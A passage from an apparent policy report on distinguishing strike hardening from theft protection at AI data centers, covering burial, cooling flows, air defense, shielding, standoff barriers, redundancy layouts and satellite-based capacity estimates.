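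### Earth cover and burial in rock

Soil and rock add mass above a structure more cheaply than concrete does, but using them requires excavation. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 manual that the military has since cancelled, classifies structures by depth. A building that rises above the ground counts as aboveground even if it is covered by a steep mound of soil. A building well below the surface is deep-buried if the ground above it can absorb an explosion directly overhead, and shallow-buried if it can't.

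Air-raid shelters are usually buried just below the surface, with blast doors and winding entrances to weaken a blast wave. This design can protect against attack drones, fragments and nearby explosions. Whether a shelter stops a bomb or missile depends on the weapon and on how much earth and concrete cover it.

Ukraine has started burying substations to protect its grid. By February 2026 Ukrenergo had put one substation in an underground concrete bunker and begun a second, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports similar work at two substations in the Zaporizhzhia region. The economic argument for burial is that a Shahed drone costs far less than the missile that shoots it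 down, while a transformer takes months to replace. Burial could greatly reduce the damage that such a cheap drone can do.

Builders usually make a shallow-buried structure by digging a pit, casting a concrete box in it and putting the soil back on top. The pit and the box may be visible for months. Once the box is covered, an observer would have to look for ramps, entrances, air vents or an unusually regular patch of new ground.

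Deep burial gives the strongest passive protection. The Army's manual describes chambers hundreds or even thousands of feet down, usually in hard rock, as "almost invulnerable", but it dates from 1986, before the heaviest bunker-busting bombs now in service. It also describes deep sites as the most expensive to build and the most troublesome to operate, and recommends them for one-of-a-kind facilities such as command centers. People, air and communications still have to get in and out, so every deep site has some structures at or near the surface.

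Tunneling leaves a lot of rock to dispose of. Digging a cavern for a 9,300-square-meter hall with a 12-meter ceiling would produce about 110,000 cubic meters of rock, which would take up even more space once broken up. Observers could look for tunnel entrances, heaps of excavated rock and a steady stream of trucks. Using an old mine avoids most of this digging and hauling because the cavern already exists.

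One such mine is Lefdal in Norway, which has operated as a commercial data center since 2017. Its halls are 700 meters inside a mountain, and little of the site is visible from outside. The owners had commercial reasons to choose the mine, since building there costs them 40 to 50 percent of what an above-ground data center would, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. Rock overhead can therefore strongly protect a site against attack even if nobody chose the site for that purpose.

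### Jammers and interceptors

Active defenses try to stop a weapon before it arrives. Jammers block the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. They have little effect on a drone that needs neither. Guns or short-range missiles can shoot drones down, and interceptor drones can ram them.

Defending against bigger weapons costs much more. RUSI's *Fighting for the Light* recommends American Patriot air-defense batteries against Russian ballistic missiles and shorter-range systems against Shahed drones. The general in charge of the Pentagon's drone task force has talked of selling interceptor drones to US agencies for about $1,000 each. A Patriot battery costs far more than a data center company could afford, even if a government let it buy one.

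Shortages of defensive equipment are common even in wartime. Ukrenergo spent about 409 million hryvnias on electronic warfare systems in 2024, but by the end of the year only 10 of its 22 priority sites had the full equipment. RUSI warns that air defense alone will not prevent damage to substations, because Russia can plan complex strikes to get around it. The International Energy Agency recommends combining air defense with sandbags, netting and concrete, and credits the combination with repelling some recent attacks.

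Active defenses require little construction. A jammer may be just a few antennas on a mast. Radars and launchers are larger, but many travel on trucks and can arrive or leave within a day. A battery that protects a data center might also be many kilometers away, guarding a whole city. So an image without launchers is weak evidence that a site has no air defense.

Launchers are much more informative. Governments generally reserve the right to shoot down aircraft or jam radio signals, so a site with such defenses probably has official support. After the Yandex strikes, Russia's digital development minister said his ministry and the Defense Ministry were discussing how to protect the company's sites.

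Guards can also look for drone pilots. The Pentagon's task force notes that people flying commercial drones are often one to three miles away, and recommends patrols well outside the fence. This only works against short-range drones, because a Shahed can fly in from another country.

### Can something this hot go underground?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can sabotage AI projects partly because frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be moved easily underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. If they are right, an observer can mostly ignore burial as a form of protection against strikes.

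A simple calculation shows how serious the problem is. The flow of air or water needed to carry heat away is

flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

where specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree Celsius. Take a site that gives off 100 megawatts, and let the air or water warm by 10 degrees on its way through:

- Air: 100,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 10) ≈ 8,300 cubic meters per second
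- Water: 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.4 cubic meters per second

Even at 10 meters per second, the outgoing air would need shafts with a total opening of about 830 square meters, roughly the area of three tennis courts, and the incoming air would need the same again. According to the Army's manual, getting rid of heat with outside air "quickly becomes impractical" in a hardened structure. The water, moving at 2 meters per second, would fit in a pipe about 1.2 meters across, with a second pipe for the return. A bigger temperature rise would reduce both flows in proportion.

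Pipes can carry heat out of a mountain, and the Lefdal mine already does this on a commercial scale. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) reports that the mine has 80 megawatts of capacity in use and 90 megawatts of heat exchangers, which pass the heat to cold water from a nearby fjord. The owners plan to add hundreds of megawatts more. Lefdal houses a Norwegian supercomputer with 304 Nvidia AI chips. It is not a frontier AI site, but heat from a frontier model's chips is no harder to move than heat from other chips.

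Most sites are not next to a 500-meter-deep fjord. Without a large body of cold water, a site has to release its heat into the air through cooling towers or dry coolers, which must stand where air can reach them. A one-gigawatt campus would also need ten times the flow, about 24 cubic meters of water per second at the same temperature rise, which is as much as a small river carries. Many sites would have to pump that water around a closed loop and cool it again at the surface.

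The Army's solution was to use ordinary cooling towers in peacetime and switch to protected towers or stored cold water during an attack. A protected tower is typically a reinforced-concrete cylinder. *Waste Heat Disposal*, a chapter of the same manual, describes storing the cold water in long, tunnel-shaped underground reservoirs, where the surrounding rock absorbs some of the heat.

Stored water works well for cooling a command post but badly for cooling a large data center. If the water warmed by 10 degrees, cooling a 100-megawatt site for one day would take about 206,000 cubic meters, enough to fill more than 80 Olympic swimming pools. Letting the water warm by 30 degrees would cut that to about 69,000 cubic meters, which would still require a very large tunnel. Generating the power underground would add to the problem, since diesel engines need air and give off a lot of heat.

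A data center may not need to keep running throughout an attack. The Army's manual distinguishes three kinds of site: those that have to operate continuously, those that shut down, seal their openings and resume work after repairs, and those that only need to keep their contents intact. A training run could fit the second category, because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can restart. A protected archive of model weights would fit the third and need hardly any cooling. A service that an army relies on during a war would probably have to meet the first, which is by far the hardest.

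Heat therefore makes burial inconvenient but doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that data centers cannot "easily" go underground, which still seems fair for most sites. I think cost and time are bigger obstacles than heat, given what Ukraine pays to bury a single substation. A sufficiently worried government might accept both, and the UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

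Burying a data center would hide its halls, but the equipment that releases their heat would usually stay at the surface, perhaps in a separate plant. If that equipment were not separately protected, an attack might stop the data center from running even if the chips and data survived. The equipment could also reveal the site's size. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*, an entry in a directory of AI data centers, estimates a site's power partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment.

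The table below has the same columns as the one for theft protection. It lists the threats each feature is designed for, though a particular example may be weaker or stronger.

| Feature | Threat stopped | External trace | Record trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting, cables and cages | Small drones; steel cages may set off larger ones early | Poles or frames over outdoor equipment; mesh may be hard to see | Orders for netting, cable or steel mesh |
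| Tents and screens | None directly; they hide equipment from drone pilots | Clear, but what is underneath is not | Purchase or rental orders |
| Sandbag, gabion or concrete walls | Fragments and blast from near misses | Clear during and after construction | Orders for gabions, bulk bags or wall panels |
| Concrete shelters over key equipment | Direct hits by attack drones; missile fragments | Clear, especially before the roof goes on | Structural drawings, concrete and steel orders |
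| Missile-resistant concrete structures | Direct hits by some missiles, though Ukraine has not finished or tested its own | Very large works over a long period | Major structural contracts, blast specifications |
| Hardened roof over a hall | Drones and fragments; some missiles or bombs if thick enough | Dense reinforcement during construction; little afterwards | Roof drawings and load calculations |
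| Earth-covered structure | Drones, fragments and nearby blasts; some direct hits, depending on depth | Pit and concrete box, later ramps and vents | Excavation and waterproofing contracts |
| Halls deep in rock | Most conventional weapons | Tunnel entrances and spoil heaps, unless the cavern already existed | Tunneling contracts, geological surveys |
| Protected towers and stored cooling water | Loss of ordinary cooling during an attack | Concrete towers or reservoir excavation; little once buried | Tower, tank and pipe drawings |
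| Jammers | Drones that rely on radio links or satellite navigation | Small antennas, easy to miss | Equipment orders, government permissions |
| Interceptors and air-defense missiles | Drones; ballistic missiles if the system is advanced enough | Radars and launchers, often mobile or far away | Defense contracts, often secret |

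## Sort the structures that serve both purposes

Some structures appear both at sites protected against theft and at sites protected against attack. A steel-lined room can keep secrets from leaking out or block an electromagnetic pulse, and a concrete wall resists both burglars and bomb fragments. Owners also build similar structures for reasons unrelated to theft or attack. For each of five such structures, the table gives the possible reasons for building it and the detail that best distinguishes those reasons.

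| Structure | Reason against theft | Reason against strikes | Innocent reason | Most useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff and vehicle barriers | Delays intruders; weakens stray signals | Weakens the blast from a vehicle bomb | Zoning setbacks, noise limits, room to expand | Where guards search vehicles, and whether outdoor equipment has standoff too |
| Thick windowless walls | Slow to cut through; block sound | Absorb blast and fragments | Cheap concrete panels, fire and storm codes | Whether drawings specify a blast load |
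| Shielded steel enclosures | Keep radio emissions in | Keep an electromagnetic pulse out | Radio testing, interference, lightning | Whether power and cooling have protection too |
| Underground siting | Few entrances to guard | Earth or rock overhead | Cheap existing caverns, shelter laws | Who dug the space, and what is in it |
| Counter-drone sensors | Warn of drones with cameras or receivers | Warn of attack drones | Trespass, privacy and safety | Whether they detect drones that send no radio signals |

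### Standoff and vehicle barriers

A fence set well back from a building gives guards more time to catch an intruder. It also keeps eavesdroppers away from the weak signals that computers give off. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a guide in the trade magazine *In Compliance*, notes that SCIFs often use this distance. The same fence can keep a truck bomb far enough away to weaken its blast.

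Engineers estimate the effect with cube-root scaling, also called Hopkinson scaling. As Trombetta (2021), in *Quick Reference Guide for Terms Used in Air Blast Research and Experimentation*, explains, two charges of the same explosive and shape, set off in the same air, produce the same pressure at the same scaled distance:

scaled distance = R ÷ W^(1/3)

Here R is the distance from the charge and W is the charge's mass. If R doubles, the cube root of W can also double without raising the peak pressure, so W can be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large. This is because the energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and a sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume. A charge twice as heavy requires only about 26 percent more distance to keep the peak pressure the same. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook on vehicle barriers, bases the same formula on tests.

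At twice the distance, the larger charge can do more damage with the same peak pressure, because its blast lasts about twice as long and delivers a greater total impulse to the wall. Standoff is still cost-effective where land is cheap, and *Protection against attacks with the use of explosives* describes it as usually the most economical way to make a site less vulnerable. Standoff does not protect against a drone or missile, which can fly over the fence.

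US military buildings once commonly had long setbacks. *Revisions to Antiterrorism Criteria for Buildings*, a 2019 bulletin from the US Army Corps of Engineers, says a standard issued in December 2018 effectively dropped the old minimum distances to parking and roads. The military had based those distances partly on the size of the bomb it expected. The new standard keeps a 10-meter unobstructed space around each building, where people may usually park, and a clear zone of 6 or 15 meters next to the installation's perimeter. Designers can still add more after analyzing the threats at a site. NAVFAC Far East (2024), a US Navy engineering command, says the minimum measures are not tied to any identified threat.

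A deep setback at a new US military site may therefore reflect a specific worry about bombs. A deep setback at a commercial data center is more likely to be due to zoning rules, noise limits or land kept for expansion.

A barrier that can stop a truck is only a slight clue to whether a data center is guarding against theft or attack, because thieves can also ram a gate to steal chips. A common American rating, M50, means that a barrier stopped a 15,000-pound (6,800-kilogram) truck traveling at 50 miles per hour, which an ordinary chain-link fence would not do.

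Vehicle searches are more informative. An owner who fears a bomb wants guards to search arriving trucks far from the building, while one who fears theft cares at least as much about departing trucks, which guards can search at the loading dock. A wide gap between the fence and the outdoor equipment also suggests protection against attack. If the fence is far from the hall but close to the transformers and chillers, the owner probably didn't plan to keep computing after an explosion.

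### Thick windowless walls

Many builders of server halls use concrete wall panels because they are cheap and resist fire, so a thick windowless wall is poor evidence of whether the owner fears theft or attack.

Storm codes can make the walls stronger still. ICC 500, the American storm-shelter standard, requires walls in the most severe tornado zone to withstand a 15-pound (6.8-kilogram) length of timber fired at 100 miles per hour. Florida's code for its highest-risk hurricane zone uses a 9-pound timber at about 34 miles per hour. Building codes don't generally make data centers meet the shelter standard, but an owner in tornado country might choose to, so storms are a more plausible reason for heavy construction in Oklahoma than in Dublin.

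A wall's specifications can show which threat its designers had in mind. Specifications for storm protection list wind speeds and debris tests. A wall that passes those tests can stop flying debris, but the tests involve no explosion. Specifications for protection against intruders list resistance to tools, and those for protection against eavesdroppers list sound ratings. Only a design against explosions needs a blast load, meaning the pressure of the blast and how long it lasts.

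Some features that sound like blast protection are now routine on American bases. The 2018 standard requires laminated glass at least 6 millimeters thick in occupied buildings, but no longer requires blast-resistant windows or doors. Exterior doors only have to open outward, so that they tend to fail away from the people inside. New buildings also have to meet rules against progressive collapse, in which the loss of one column brings down much of the structure. A heavy frame or laminated window at such a site may therefore have been installed to meet these rules rather than because of a specific fear of attack.

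### Shielded steel enclosures

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics, partly by sending surges through cables. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth could produce one over a huge area. Shielding against a pulse is strike protection in the sense that it keeps a site working after an attack, but the shielding can be a thin steel enclosure, which won't stop a bomb.

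TEMPEST shielding contains emissions from inside a facility. *UFC 3-520-01* (2002), a US military design manual, distinguishes this from protection against outside signals, but the same metal can do both. The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-188-125-1, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), notes that a pulse barrier can also be used to meet emanations-security requirements.

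The strength of the shielding does not show whether the owner wanted to protect against theft or attack. The National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) recommends at least 30 decibels for sites that can tolerate only minutes of interruption, and at least 80 for those that can tolerate only seconds. These levels reduce an electric field to about 3 percent and 0.01 percent of its original strength. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for 100 decibels in its shielded racks, so a buyer with either purpose could order the same panels.

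Weak shielding can be more informative than strong shielding. In Compliance explains that the foil in a typical SCIF wall extends only a few inches across the floor and ceiling. Screws pierce it, and the design does not require shielded doors or electrical filters. Such foil may contain weak emissions, especially if the fence is some distance away, but it is far from a sealed metal box. Foil in the walls is therefore decent evidence of theft protection without pulse protection.

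Keeping eavesdroppers at a distance cannot easily replace a sealed box. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a reduction of 100 decibels (a factor of 10 billion) would require 100,000 times the distance, such as 100 kilometers instead of one meter.

A sealed enclosure is ambiguous by itself, but what else the owner protected can help show its purpose. The Department of Defense standard covers all the equipment a site needs for its mission during and after an electromagnetic pulse, including power generation, power distribution and environmental control. Nearly all of this equipment goes inside the barrier. Equipment that cannot work there, such as radio antennas and evaporative heat exchangers, needs its own protection. The site must also be able to generate enough power to operate without the commercial grid. The National Coordinating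 Center for Communications recommends 30 days of protected power and fuel at its two highest levels of protection.

A TEMPEST enclosure needs to cover only equipment that handles secrets and the wires that might carry them out. Generators and chillers handle no secrets, so pulse-rated surge protection on the generators and cooling controls would suggest that the owner wanted to keep computing through an attack.

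Pulse-resistant entrances are easy to mistake for the mantraps that stop intruders, because they often have two shielded doors with a vestibule between them. Pulse protection also has no single layout to look for, since the US military's 2021 revision of MIL-STD-188-125-1 sets performance requirements without mandating a design. At US military sites, a missing label is weak evidence that a protection is absent. Under the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), drawings may call a SCIF a "controlled area", and TEMPEST countermeasures are classified once a document links them to a physical location.

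Shielded rooms also have civilian uses, such as testing radio equipment or protecting instruments from interference. The National Coordinating Center puts its most expensive level of pulse protection at 1 to 5 percent of the cost of a new system, if planned from the start, and the next level down at far less than 1 percent for many sites. A cautious bank might buy either level as insurance, so pulse protection need not mean that the owner expects a war.

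### Underground siting and shelter laws

An underground site with one or two entrances is easier to guard than a building with doors on every side, and rock weakens signals that an eavesdropper might intercept. Rock or soil overhead can also stop weapons. But many data centers are underground because the space had already been excavated for another purpose. Besides the Lefdal mine in Norway, examples include Iron Mountain's data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania and Pionen, a Cold War civil-defense shelter in Stockholm that the internet provider Bahnhof converted.

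A newly excavated space is much stronger evidence than a reused mine that the owner is concerned about strikes, particularly where cheap flat land is available nearby. The evidence is stronger still if the owner also protects the equipment that brings in power and releases heat.

Cooling can even explain why servers are placed in sealed steel capsules on the seabed, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) describe in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Microsoft's Project Natick spent only 3 percent of its power on cooling in an early test, and servers in its later capsule failed at about one-eighth the rate of those at a comparable site on land. The steel keeps out seawater, and any protection against thieves is a side effect. Teague and colleagues think underwater sites are a less likely way to hide computing than underground or disguised sites on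 land.

Some countries require civil-defense shelters in ordinary buildings, which could lead an observer to mistake legal compliance for hardening. The rules differ in whether they would apply to a data center:

- **Finland:** The Rescue Act of 2011 requires shelters in new buildings of at least 1,200 square meters where people live, work or stay permanently. The threshold for industrial and storage buildings is 1,500 square meters. A large, staffed data center would normally exceed either, though authorities can grant exemptions.
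- **Switzerland:** The civil-protection law in force since 2021 places the duty on new homes, care homes and hospitals. An ordinary commercial data center falls outside it.
- **Israel:** The Civil Defense Law of 1951 and its regulations make protected space a condition of most building permits, for workplaces as well as homes. A staffed data center would normally need some.
- **China:** The Civil Air Defense Law of 1996 requires new civilian buildings in cities to include basements that can serve as air-raid shelters. Industrial production buildings are generally exempt, so the answer for a data center may depend on how local officials classify it. Owners can sometimes pay a fee instead.

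These laws change, so an observer would need to check the version that applied when officials approved the building.

The contents and size of the protected space help distinguish a required shelter from a hardened data hall. A shelter needs filtered air, toilets and only enough room for a data center's small staff. Finnish owners may use their shelters for storage in peacetime but must be able to clear them within 72 hours, which would be hard to do with rows of running servers. Chinese sites are harder to judge because the rules can require a basement as large as the building's ground floor, so a large reinforced basement in a Chinese city may exist only to comply with the law.

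### Counter-drone sensors

A small drone can carry a camera to a window or a radio receiver to a roof, so a thief can get around the distance that a wide perimeter provides. An owner who relied on that distance to weaken stray signals may have to watch the air as well as the fence. Attack drones are another reason to install drone sensors, and some owners only want to keep hobbyists and news photographers away.

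Sensors give warning but don't stop anything. Many simple systems detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot. They suit an owner worried about commercial drones, but miss a drone that follows a programmed route without transmitting. Radar, cameras and microphones can pick up such a drone, at least in good conditions.

Long-range radar connected to air defenses would suggest strike protection, while a few radio receivers on the roof would fit any of the three explanations. Most sites with only sensors belong in the ambiguous group, because few private owners have permission to jam or shoot down what they detect.

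### How much of the site is protected

These comparisons suggest a general rule. Theft protection concentrates around the secrets, while strike protection must cover everything the computing depends on.

The rule follows from what each attacker needs. A thief needs one readable copy of the weights, and armor around a generator doesn't protect that copy. The owner can reduce the area that needs protection from theft by keeping fewer copies in fewer rooms. An attacker who wants to stop the computing can do so by disabling any essential part, whether or not it holds a secret.

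A simple calculation shows why armoring the hall alone helps so little. Suppose that the computing needs the hall, the power supply and the cooling, and that damage to each is independent. Then:

chance the computing continues = chance the hall survives × chance the power survives × chance the cooling survives

If the hall has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack and the other two have 50 percent each, the chance that all three survive is 22.5 percent. Raising the hall's chance to 99 percent increases that only to about 25 percent. This calculation treats damage to each part as independent. In a real attack, one explosion can hit several parts, but the weakest parts still limit the chance that all three survive.

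The rule therefore works best on equipment that the computing depends on but that holds no secrets, such as transformers, generators and chillers. Substantial protection of this equipment, especially overhead, is hard to explain as protection against theft.

The best-documented cases fit the rule. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reserves its shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models. The military electromagnetic pulse standard extends protection to power and cooling, and Ukraine built concrete shelters over transformers. These cases are only a modest test, because two of the three are design standards rather than surveys of finished sites. The exceptions show more clearly where the rule could mislead.

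At a large AI site, nearly every rack may hold model weights. The SL5 draft places training, inference and fine-tuning of the most sensitive models inside Weight Enclaves, so theft protection could cover an entire hall. An observer who saw shielding or strong walls around the whole building might wrongly conclude that they were built to withstand a strike. The observer could tell the two purposes apart only by looking at the equipment outside the hall.

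Outdoor walls can also be misread. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and some American utilities later built walls to block rifle fire. Other walls contain noise or stop a transformer fire from spreading. None of these purposes requires a roof, so a wall without one is much weaker evidence of concern about drones than a covered enclosure.

Coverage is also a poor way to tell protection against strikes from protection against storms. A tornado can disable a chiller as easily as a drone can, so an owner worried about tornadoes also has reason to protect outdoor equipment. The local climate and the loads on the drawings are better guides.

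The rule can also miss strike protection. An owner who expects to lose a site may protect only a backup copy of the weights in a small hardened vault and plan to resume work elsewhere. From outside, the vault would look like theft protection because it is small and built around a secret. It may also have the same concrete walls and heavy door as a vault built to stop thieves.

GitHub, a company that hosts software code, did something similar in 2020, when it stored copies of public code on film, which needs no servers, deep in a former coal mine on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The code was already public, so the purpose was not secrecy. For model weights, the vault's location is a better clue than its construction, because a distant extra copy helps the weights survive a strike but adds to the risk of theft. A hardened vault in another region, with no computers nearby that could run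 the model, suggests that the owner is preparing for the possible loss of the main site.

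## Tell wartime redundancy from ordinary reliability

A distant copy of the weights is one kind of spare, and data centers have many others. Engineers count spares from N, the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. If a site needs five chillers, having six makes it N+1 and having ten makes it 2N. Owners have plenty of peacetime reasons to buy spares, so having ten chillers doesn't necessarily mean that the owner expects to lose some in a war.

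Uptime Institute (2021), a company that certifies data centers, describes four tiers of protection against breakdowns. A Tier I site has its own power and cooling, including a generator. Tier II adds spare chillers, pumps and generators. At Tier III, a second path for power and cooling lets staff shut down any component for maintenance without interrupting the computers. At Tier IV, the computers keep running even if a component fails without warning. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*, most owners build to Tier III, partly because maintenance is frequent and working on live electrical equipment is dangerous.

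A short calculation shows why the first spare is such a good buy. Suppose a site needs five chillers, and each is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With exactly five, the site is short of cooling whenever any of them is down:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent of the time, or about 430 hours a year

With six, it is short only when at least two are down together:

1 − 0.99^6 − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.15 percent of the time, or about 13 hours a year

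Even without an attack, one extra chiller cuts the shortfall by a factor of more than 30. Outages are also expensive. Robb (2026), in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*, reports that 57 percent of major incidents now cost more than $100,000. AI sites have a further reason to buy spares. Their power demand swings rapidly, which is making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out much sooner than expected, according to Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*.

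Large generators are also weak evidence of war planning. *Mission Related* (Traver 2020), a presentation on Uptime's tiers, treats the loss of grid power as an expected event. Tier III and Tier IV sites need generators that can carry the full load for an unlimited time. The size of the fuel tanks is a better guide to how long the owner expects to be cut off.

Some owners are now buying less redundancy. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that some designers, encouraged by the use of fuel cells, gas turbines and large batteries, are accepting lower resilience in return for speed and lower cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers, says that backup generators sometimes cover much less than a site's peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A missing generator yard is therefore weak evidence that the owner feels safe from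 attack. If the trend continues, a full set of generators at a very large site may become more informative, because fewer owners will buy one routinely.

### Would the spares survive the same hit?

The chiller calculation assumes that chillers break down independently, which is roughly true when the cause is a worn bearing. But one explosion can destroy a working chiller and its spare together. Protection against attack depends on how much equipment one hit can disable and whether the rest can carry the load.

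Suppose two sites each have to shed 100 megawatts (MW) of heat. Site A has six 20 MW cooling blocks in one yard and needs five of them, so it is N+1. Site B has two separate yards of 100 MW each, so it is 2N. If an attack disables one whole yard, site A has no cooling left, while site B still has all it needs.

Site B has more equipment than site A, but separating the equipment matters more than having more of it. The table compares these sites with four other ways to arrange cooling for the same 100 MW load. It assumes that every yard can cool the whole hall and that one hit disables exactly one yard.

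| Arrangement | Total cooling | Cooling left after losing one yard |
|---|---|---|
| Site A: six 20 MW blocks in one yard | 120 MW | 0 MW |
| Ten 20 MW blocks in one yard | 200 MW | 0 MW |
| Two yards of three 20 MW blocks | 120 MW | 60 MW |
| Site B: two yards of 100 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Three yards of 50 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| Six yards of one 20 MW block | 120 MW | 100 MW |

The last arrangement has exactly as much equipment as site A, yet it would lose nothing that it needs. The second has as much as site B and would lose everything. In general, a site with k equal yards can lose any one of them and still carry its load if

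total cooling = load × k ÷ (k − 1)

An owner who spreads the equipment widely therefore needs less spare capacity to survive the loss of a yard than an owner who puts it in two places. But the wider layout means paying for more pipes, pumps and land, which may be why 2N in two places is easier to run.

The 60 MW in the third row is still useful. Operators can slow chips down or switch some off, so a training run might continue at perhaps 60 percent of its normal speed. A service that has promised its customers full capacity would have a harder time.

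Even site B can withstand the loss of only one yard, and an attacker may hit both. Its yards also need separate pumps, pipes and power. If both depend on one pump house or substation, the site has a single point of failure despite its nominal 2N design. Tier III designs can have such weak points, because the tier requires only that staff can take each component out of service in a planned way.

Tier IV comes closer to what an owner would want in wartime. Siemens lists it as the only tier that requires continuous cooling and compartmentalization, which means keeping redundant systems physically apart so that one failure, such as a burst pipe or a faulty switchboard, doesn't take down the backup too. But Traver lists intentional sabotage among the events that a Tier IV site may not withstand. A wall between two rooms may be enough to contain a burst pipe, but an explosion could easily knock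 out both rooms.

Site B could therefore belong to a bank that wants a Tier IV data center or to an owner who fears drones. Its layout is good evidence that the site could keep running after losing a yard, but much weaker evidence that the owner was preparing for an attack. That second inference is stronger if the yards are much farther apart than fire safety or maintenance would require, or if the owner has also put walls or cover around them.

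### Estimating capacity from visible cooling equipment

An outsider could look for spare cooling by estimating how much a site has and subtracting what it needs. Epoch AI has published the most detailed open method for the first half of this. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and fans, and measure the fans and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. Then:

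IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

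At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

That match is closer than the method usually achieves. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. The model was tuned partly on those comparisons, so the range probably understates its usual error. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

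Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much bigger errors. The analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used the method to estimate the capacity of xAI's Colossus in Memphis at roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity was 300 MW. Colossus may be harder to estimate than most sites because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Satellite images also can't show how fast the fans are turning, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of view.

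These errors are a serious problem for anyone looking for spare cooling units. The formula has no separate term for spares, so an analyst who applied it to site B would conclude that the site draws about twice its actual power. To find the spare cooling, the analyst needs an independent estimate of the load, such as one based on the number of chips, and a cooling estimate accurate enough to compare with it.

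Suppose the analyst knows that the load is exactly 100 MW. The next table shows what the cooling estimate might be under two assumptions about its error. The first is that the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. The second uses the spread at Colossus, where the range was about two-thirds to five-thirds of the expected figure.

| True cooling capacity | Estimate within a factor of 1.4 | Estimate with the Colossus spread |
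|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, no spares | 71–140 MW | 67–167 MW |
| 120 MW, as at site A | 86–168 MW | 80–200 MW |
| 200 MW, as at site B | 143–280 MW | 133–333 MW |

One spare block in six can't be detected under either assumption. Under the first assumption, a complete second set can just be distinguished from no spares, though one estimate in five would still fall outside the range. Under the second, an estimate of 150 MW is consistent with all three sites. In practice the load is uncertain too, so even a complete second set would often be hard to detect from the total.

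### Why layout is better evidence than totals

High-resolution images show where the cooling towers, generators and substations are, so an analyst can see that equipment stands in two yards on opposite sides of a hall without knowing how much heat either can remove. Layout determines how much would survive the loss of one yard, so an error in estimating total cooling capacity matters much less. A site with all its heat-rejection equipment in one yard would lose all of it if that yard were lost, whether the capacity there was 120 MW or 200 MW.

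Two similar substations at a site don't always mean that one backs up the other. For Colossus, the local utility planned two substations of about 150 MW each, beside a small existing one. xAI had asked for 300 MW in total, so the site needed both, and losing either would have cut its supply roughly in half. An observer might still mistake one for the other's backup because they look alike from above.

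Separate cooling yards on a large campus can also look like wartime redundancy. A campus of ten halls may have ten yards because each hall needs its own. If the yards can't share their load, losing one stops one hall while the other nine continue. This is useful resilience, even though the owner didn't plan for it. Whether the yards can share their load depends on pipes and valves that are usually underground or indoors, though pipe trenches between yards may be visible during construction.

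Too little is visible from outside at some sites for either approach to work. Standard AWS buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model, but expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

Drawings could show which yard serves which hall and whether the two sets of pipes are separate, but the finished site may not match them. Uptime Institute says builders execute more than 85 percent of data center designs incorrectly. It sells inspections that catch such mistakes, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower rate would be a reason to compare the drawings with the site.

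### Second sites

Likewise, a whole second site is a useful spare only if it would still work after the same attack and can take over the job.

Cloud companies divide their service into regions mainly to be close to customers, comply with data laws and contain ordinary failures. Those regions also proved valuable in wartime, when most AWS customers in the Gulf recovered from backups or surviving data elsewhere. But a backup preserves only data, so the customer still has to find chips to run the workload. That may be easy for a payroll database and nearly impossible for a training run that needs 100,000 of the best processors.

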